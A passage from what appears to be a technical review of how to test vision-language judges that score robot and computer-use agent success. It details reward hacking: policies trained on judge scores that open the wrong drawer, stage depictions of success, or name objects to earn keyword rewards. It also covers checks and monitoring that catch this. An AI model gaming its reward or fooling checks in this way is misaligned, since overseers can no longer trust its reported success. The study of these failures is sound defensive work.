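independent ones. With 12 scenes, five clips in each and a correlation of 0.5, 60 clips are worth about 20, and zero errors would then allow a rate of up to 14%. New drawers, rooms and lighting are therefore worth more than extra clips of the same scene.

### What an acceptance is worth

As with the judges in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, the chance that an acceptance is right depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attempts succeed. WebJudge with o4-mini had a false positive rate of 0.22 and a false negative rate of 0.33 on Microsoft's in-house set, so it would accept 134 of the 200 successes and 176 of the 800 failures. Only 43% of its acceptances would be right. The Universal Verifier's rates were 0.01 and 0.32, so it would accept 136 successes and 8 failures, and 94% of its acceptances would be right. The two judges would accept almost the same number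 of successes, so the difference comes from the failures they accept.

| Attempts that succeed | Right acceptances, WebJudge | Right acceptances, Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 78% |
| 20% | 43% | 94% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% |

The 94% is uncertain because the in-house set had only about 59 failures. A rate of 0.01 therefore means about one accepted failure at most. The confidence interval for 1 in 59 extends to 9%, and if the true rate were that high, only 65% of the acceptances would be right.

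The frequency of depictions matters in the same way. If the judge accepts a share α₀ of failures without a depiction and α₁ of failures with one, and a share δ of all failures contain one, its overall false positive rate is

α = (1 − δ)α₀ + δα₁.

If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failures without a depiction of success (α₀) and 30% of failures with one (α₁), its overall error rate on failures is 3.4% when 5% of them contain a depiction and 24.4% when 80% do. The overall rate from a two-factor test set depends mostly on how many depictions the testers included, so a developer should report α₀ and α₁ separately.

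Choosing which attempts to label by the judge's verdict saves work, but it measures how often each verdict is wrong instead of how often the judge misses a success or accepts a failure. For *CUA-Universe* (2026), people scored 480 attempts that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected. Of the accepted attempts, 475 were full successes and five were partial ones, while 25 of the rejected attempts were full successes. The paper calls this a false negative rate of 5.2%, but 25 in 480 is the share of rejections that were wrong. A false negative rate is the share of successes that the judge rejected. With these counts, that would be 5% if the judge had accepted half of all attempts and 17% if it had accepted a fifth. The published agreement of 97.0%, which the team reweighted to the true acceptance rates, implies that the judge accepted roughly half, so the two figures are close here.

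### Unfamiliar depictions and rejected successes

A check can learn the depictions its developer used to build it, so the developer should keep whole types of depiction out of training, prompt writing and threshold setting, as in the leave-one-out tests for face recognition. Holding out some tablet photos isn't enough if the judge was built using photos of other tablets. Similarly, *AGENTHORIZON* reserves 162 items for development and keeps both halves of each pair on the same side of the split.

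Navasardyan and colleagues' results suggest how much better a judge can do on its own developers' data than on other data. Guardian, a VLM trained to detect robot failures, had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and 0.74 on two sets of attempts from its developers. On the other eleven sets that had both successes and failures, it averaged 0.60. Some of those sets may be harder, but Guardian's rank also fell. It beat all twelve other judges on the first set, but Gemini 3 Flash beat it on every other set.

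The developer also needs to limit how many real successes the judge may reject, since a judge that rejects everything never accepts a depiction. If the judge gives a probability, the developer can use the development clips to choose a threshold that rejects at most, say, 10% of successes. The developer then keeps that threshold and measures how often the judge accepts each type of depiction in the test clips. NIST compared face liveness systems this way, fixing the rate at which they rejected real faces (BPCER) and then measuring the rate at which they accepted attacks (APCER). The limit should apply separately to successes with and without a depiction in view. Otherwise, a judge that tends to reject clips containing pictures could still meet the overall limit by accepting ordinary successes.

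A 10% limit on rejected successes may be too strict for now. On AgentHorizon's hard items, even the judge with the best balanced accuracy rejected 28% of successes, and the Universal Verifier rejected about a third on its own test sets. A looser limit is reasonable if the developer sets it before the test. The test set also needs enough successes to show that a judge meets the limit. If a judge rejects 3 of 60 successes, its measured rate is 5%, but the confidence interval extends to 13.7%, so the true rate could still be above 10%.

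### What to report

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 verifiers for robot policies and proposed nine metrics to make claims about them checkable. According to Song and colleagues, the survey also found that developers publish a verifier's error rate far less often than the success rates it produces. For a grounding check, a useful report would include:

- the number of acceptances and rejections for each combination of goal and depiction, separately for each type of depiction
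- the acceptance rate for the worst type, with its interval and the number of different scenes
- the limit on rejected successes, and whether the developer set it before the test
- the types of depiction that the developer kept out of training and tuning
- the policy that produced the attempts, and how often it really succeeded
- the source of the true labels, and how often raters disagreed before they settled on an answer
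- how the testers chose which attempts to label, and any reweighting
- the judge's exact model, prompt, inputs and threshold, and how much its results varied over repeated runs

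## Test the check against a policy trained to maximize its score

A fixed test set contains attempts by policies that existed when it was built. Training on the judge's score then produces a different policy, which repeats whatever scored well. Suppose a judge accepts one failure in a thousand. A test with 300 failures would miss this fault about three times in four. A training run with 5,000 attempts, most of them failures, would trigger it about five times, and each time training would make the same behavior more likely. The image generator that wrote "sixx" above eight turtles may have learned to add lettering this way.

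### Classifiers that robots learned to fool

Robotics researchers ran into this problem early with success classifiers. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* trained a real robot arm on the output of a classifier that never changed, and the arm failed all three of its tasks. The policy could reach states unlike any of the classifier's example images, and some of those states scored well by accident.

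*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy called VICE, which labels every state the policy visits as a failure and retrains the classifier after each round. This mislabels the real successes among those states. But the user's example images of similar states are labelled as successes, so the classifier's output for a real success should settle somewhere in the middle, while its output for a trick falls toward zero. If the trick and the real success look the same to the camera, the labels move both outputs in the same direction and the remedy fails.

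In a second remedy, a person labels the images that the classifier scored highest, answering 25 to 75 questions per training run. Choosing the images with the most uncertain scores worked less well, because only an image with a high score can be a false success. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Policy's states as failures | Human labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
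| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

### Why false acceptances do more damage

In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) trained a simulated arm to reach a point and deliberately corrupted its reward. One version randomly rewarded some failures as successes (false positives), and the other randomly scored some successes as failures (false negatives). The arm still learned when the false negative rate was very high, but its performance fell sharply as the false positive rate rose.

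A policy that misses some of its rewards can still learn from the others, while a false positive teaches it to do the wrong thing. False positives also do more harm because a new policy mostly fails, so even a modest false positive rate can produce more false rewards than true ones. The errors in this experiment were random, so the policy couldn't seek them out as it could with a real judge.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tied the reward errors to places in a game. One version gave no reward at some places that should have earned one, and another gave a small bonus, once per place, at places that shouldn't have. The unearned bonuses, or false positives, did more harm than the missing rewards. With a real vision-language reward in Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs when they were supposed to fetch a key. Huang and colleagues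 acknowledge that success is extremely rare in these games, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

### A study that found no reward hacking

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to find and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an emulated Android phone. CLIP compared each picture with the goal and with a list of other goals, and the agent earned a reward if the goal's share of the total exceeded a cutoff. True success rose along with this reward but stayed below it throughout. The researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget.

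Comparing the goal with alternatives may have helped, since a picture had to match the right goal better than the others. The tasks may also have offered few ways to fake success. But a longer run could have ended differently, and the definition of reward hacking was narrow because it required true reward to drop while the judge's reward kept climbing. It would not have counted a policy that learned both to succeed more often and to fool the judge more often.

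### Scores that rose without success

Newer VLMs can fail this way too. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, using only Qwen3-VL-8B's verdicts as its reward. The reward rose during training, but the policy did not complete the task in any of five runs.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before training starts. It cuts a few recorded demonstrations into clips that end at different moments, so that most clips show unfinished work. A second VLM looks at the judge's mistakes on these clips and proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it scores better on

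true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate.

The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority. On a can-moving task, the false positive rate fell from 26.1% to 0%, while the share of successes accepted fell from 100% to 68.8%. Those figures come from the same three demonstrations the method used to choose the instruction, so the 0% is weak evidence about new attempts. The training results are better evidence. Policies trained with the new instructions did better in simulation, and a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as one trained with a hand-built success check.

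Some of the new instructions described the scene incorrectly. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the judge perceived it as red. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction fitted to so few recordings may stop working if the view changes. The clips also come only from good attempts, finished or unfinished, so none shows a failed attempt that contains a depiction of success.

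In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied VLMs that answer questions about pictures. In their main task, the model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL with several automatic rewards and used a much larger Qwen3-VL model to judge the results. When the reward checked only the form of the output and favored refusals, it kept rising while the quality of the answers fell.

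The larger model classified 42.6% of the smallest model's outputs as reward hacking. Adding a reward for keywords from a reference answer lowered this to 25.5%. Yao and colleagues then added a reward for mentioning visual evidence, again checked by keywords, and the rate rose to 27.7%. The model could earn the extra reward by naming objects, which made it appear to use the picture even when it didn't use it properly.

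In a separate task with charts, a VLM checked the evidence instead, and the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the opposite results to the reliability of the checker. That is plausible, but the task also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The models and their main judge belong to the same family and may share some blind spots.

### The wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a fault that can get worse while true success improves. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted an attempt as a success if the robot opened the middle drawer by at least 54 millimeters, and as a wrong-object failure if it fell short of that and opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimeters further.

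Robometer, a VLM reward model, estimated the probability of success from eight frames and the instruction, and this estimate was the policy's reward. The actual outcome was determined from the simulator's own readings, which Robometer never received. Before training, the policy succeeded on 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer on 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

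| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's reading of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The runs in the last row are the control. They started from the same policy and had the same amount of training, so the difference comes from the reward. Both outcomes rose in all five Robometer runs. A developer who tracked only true success would have seen it rise from about 17% to 27% and probably been satisfied.

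The extra wrong-object failures came mostly from attempts that would otherwise have failed in another way. In a second study with another starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had failed in other ways before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

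The effect carried over to a real robot arm without further training. Over 120 trials per condition, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the control policies 10.0%, and the Robometer policies 24.2%. The Robometer rate was 14.2 points higher than the control rate, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points.

These failures show in unusual detail how training can multiply a failure that a judge scores well. Depictions can be failures of that kind, but these were not depictions, because the robot really opened a drawer and nothing in the scene represented the middle drawer as open. They resemble the wrong Chrome setting, and a grounding check could miss either.

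### How a good accuracy figure hid the fault

Before training, Robometer seemed to separate successes from failures well, with an AUC of 0.850. But most failures were easy to recognize because the robot had accomplished very little. If w is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, the overall figure is

AUC = w · AUC(success against wrong object) + (1 − w) · AUC(success against other failures).

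Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, so w is 0.17. Robometer scored 0.914 against the other failures but 0.539 against those 72, where guessing would give 0.5. Because the easier failures made up 83% of the total, the overall score hid how poorly Robometer did on the wrong-drawer ones.

Luo and colleagues learned more about the cause by rescoring the same recordings with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer did use the instruction. But with "open the top drawer", recordings of the middle drawer still scored higher than recordings of the top one. Robometer distinguished between kinds of task but not between the two drawers.

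*RoboReward* offers some evidence for fixed tests. Across three simulated tasks, reward models with smaller errors on held-out attempts produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But that result is about true success, which also rose for the drawer policies, so it wouldn't show whether one kind of failure had become more common too.

The RoboReward models also trained on successful videos paired with wrong or slightly wrong instructions, which should have taught them to notice the wrong object. But RoboReward-8B gave the wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.95, the same as successes. Luo and colleagues recommend training examples that show the same action on another object in the same scene.

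### Which outcomes grow

The results fit a simple formula. Developers often reward a policy for high scores but penalize it for moving away from its starting point. If π₀ is the starting policy, π the new one, r the judge's reward and β the strength of the penalty, training maximizes

average r − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL measures how far the new policy's attempts have shifted from the old policy's. The best solution multiplies the probability of each attempt τ by a factor that depends only on its reward:

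π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β).

Now group the attempts by outcome. Let p(c) be the share with outcome c, and let k = 1/β, so that a larger k means stronger training. At the start of training,

growth rate of p(c) = mean reward of outcome c − mean reward of all attempts.

The growth rate is the relative change per unit of k. An outcome therefore becomes more common whenever its mean reward exceeds that of the attempts it competes with, even if it scores lower than success. In the drawer task, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.61, which was below the 0.64 average for successes but well above the 0.32 average for all attempts.

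The invented example below applies this to depictions, with k = 3.

| Outcome | Share before | Reward | exp(3r) | Share × exp(3r) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | 0.9 | 14.9 | 1.49 | 47% |
| Depiction | 5% | 0.8 | 11.0 | 0.55 | 17% |
| Other failure | 85% | 0.1 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 36% |

The shares after training are the products divided by their sum, 3.19. The share of depictions more than triples, even though the judge scores every success above every depiction. If the judge accepts anything above 0.5, its false positive rate rises from about 6% to 32% without any change to the judge, because depictions make up a much larger part of the failures.

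Stronger training raises the average reward. The share of depictions grows until that average reaches 0.8, peaking at about 21%, and then falls as successes replace them. If the two rewards were swapped, so that depictions earned 0.9 and successes 0.8, the share of successes would rise to about 49% and then fall as depictions replaced them.

Luo and colleagues saw that second pattern in a restricted version of the drawer task, where training could only choose which of 24 fixed random noise inputs to feed the policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

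The formula only reweights the starting policy's existing behavior, while real training also creates new behavior. Given the actual rise in Robometer's score, the formula predicted that wrong-object failures in the drawer task would rise by 7.2 points. The measured rise over all eight runs was 10.2 points. For the control reward, the formula predicted that these failures would fall slightly, but they rose slightly.

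### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the formula into a check that needs no training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation tasks.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher mean reward than the attempts they compete with.

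This took 120 to 512 attempts in their studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person could label that many videos by hand.

The last step requires some judgment about which attempts a failure could replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so Luo and colleagues compared it with all of them. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target, and they compared those two outcomes.

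Before training, the check was used to predict whether decoy stacks would increase in three arrangements of the cubes. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. When a decoy of nearly the same red as the target was in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so the check predicted an increase. Training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts. In the other two arrangements, the check predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero.

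Comparing decoy stacks with all attempts would probably have raised two false alarms, because published averages for the starting policy suggest that the decoys also scored above the average attempt in those two arrangements. The check was right in all nine studies, and seven of its predictions came before training. This record is strong, but it covers only two tasks, and most of the studies used some form of Robometer.

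### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Training more gently slows the growth in failures but doesn't stop it. In the second drawer study, wrong-object failures rose at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point. A reward that the check flags therefore has to change before training begins.

In simulation, Luo and colleagues did this without labels. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, and rendered the eight frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer in its original position, and the attempt looked like a failure.

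In the drawer task, this re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as the control. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, policies trained with the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

Two further tests help explain why the check worked. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not fix the problem, so the fix depended on moving things back. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved, cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because successful attempts nearly always nudged another drawer too.

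A real kitchen has no simulator state to copy, but a small classifier trained on labelled attempts is an alternative. Luo and colleagues tried one in the second drawer study. It raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, while Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. The classifier's 384 training examples included attempts by policies that had already trained against learned rewards, much like the remedy for the early robot classifiers.

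### From wrong objects to depictions

Luo and colleagues tested their check only on wrong-object failures. Applying it to depictions is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the formula doesn't depend on why a failure scores well. The developer would label each type of depiction as a separate category in the second step and compare their mean rewards in the fourth.

The main difficulty is that a starting policy may never produce a depiction of success. In that case, the developer can score staged depictions, such as the clips from the fixed test of drawers and tablets. A high score means that training would reinforce the depiction if the policy found it, but doesn't show that the policy would find it. A low score doesn't rule out the problem, since the policy might find a more convincing depiction.

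For a judge that answers only yes or no, the mean reward is the acceptance rate. A depiction that the judge accepts 1.7% of the time can therefore spread while the robot rarely succeeds, as in the earlier comparison with face checks. If the robot succeeds on half its attempts, the same depiction's average reward is far below the mean, so it should become rarer. This is a good reason to train the policy on demonstrations before training it on a judge's score. But an angle at which the judge is much easier to fool needs its own category, because the average over all angles would hide it.

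The re-rendered reward should also remove some depictions of success. In simulation, a tablet that the robot had moved in front of the camera would return to its starting place. But a hovering hand would remain in view, because the method leaves the robot where it finished. A similar check for a computer-use agent would cover the strings it typed and score the screen again. Nobody has tested these uses in training.

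The most direct test is to train a policy against the complete judge, including the grounding check, in a setting where the developer can read the true state. The setting should include tools the policy could use to depict success, such as a tablet for a robot or a text editor for a computer-use agent. Luo and colleagues' design is a good model. It uses several runs from the same starting policy, matched control runs trained on the state check, and a fixed set of starting conditions for evaluation. If no depictions appear, the developer should report how long training lasted, since more training might still produce them.

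Another test takes less compute because it requires no training. The developer runs the starting policy 16 times on a task, keeps the highest-scoring attempt, checks whether it really succeeded, and repeats this over many tasks. In the invented example, a depiction would score highest about 11% of the time, twice its original share.

### Monitoring the training run

Even a judge that passes these tests needs monitoring during training. Luo and colleagues recommend using measurements that don't depend on the reward. For a grounding check, that means reading the goal state on a sample of attempts through a sensor, a file check or human inspection.

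The developer can pause training at regular intervals and run the current policy from the same set of starting conditions each time. For each attempt, the developer should record the judge's verdict, the true state and whether a depiction was present. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 25%, about the size of the change in the drawer task, requires roughly 200 attempts at each of the two checkpoints being compared.

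Someone should also watch the highest-scoring attempts. In the second drawer study, 13 of the top 16 were wrong-object failures. Watching a few videos can therefore reveal a new trick early, although only the random sample can show how common it is.

| Judge's score | Measured success | Accepted depictions | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | No increase | Continue |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Any | Stop |
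| Rises | Rises | Increase | Stop and repair the judge |
| Flat | Rises | No increase | Continue, but check for rejected successes |

The third row is the easiest to miss because the policy really is improving. The share of accepted attempts that succeeded can also be misleading. In the invented example, with acceptance above 0.5, that share rises from 67% to 73% while depictions more than triple. The developer should count depictions as a share of all attempts and decide before training how large an increase will stop the run.

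Yao and colleagues suggest another signal for models that answer questions. They take the cases where the trained model earned a higher reward than the original model, and measure what share of the trained model's outputs in those cases are reward hacking. If this share is higher than the share among all outputs, the reward gains are concentrated in the hacked outputs. This measure doesn't check whether the original output was already a failure, so comparing the true result on the same task before and after training would be more informative.

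After stopping, the developer can return to the last saved policy from before the increase, repair the judge, and repeat the check with the new depictions included. The monitoring results should not be used in the reward. If the developer also uses them to choose among many saved policies, the final measurement needs new attempts, because the chosen policy may have scored well on the old ones by chance.
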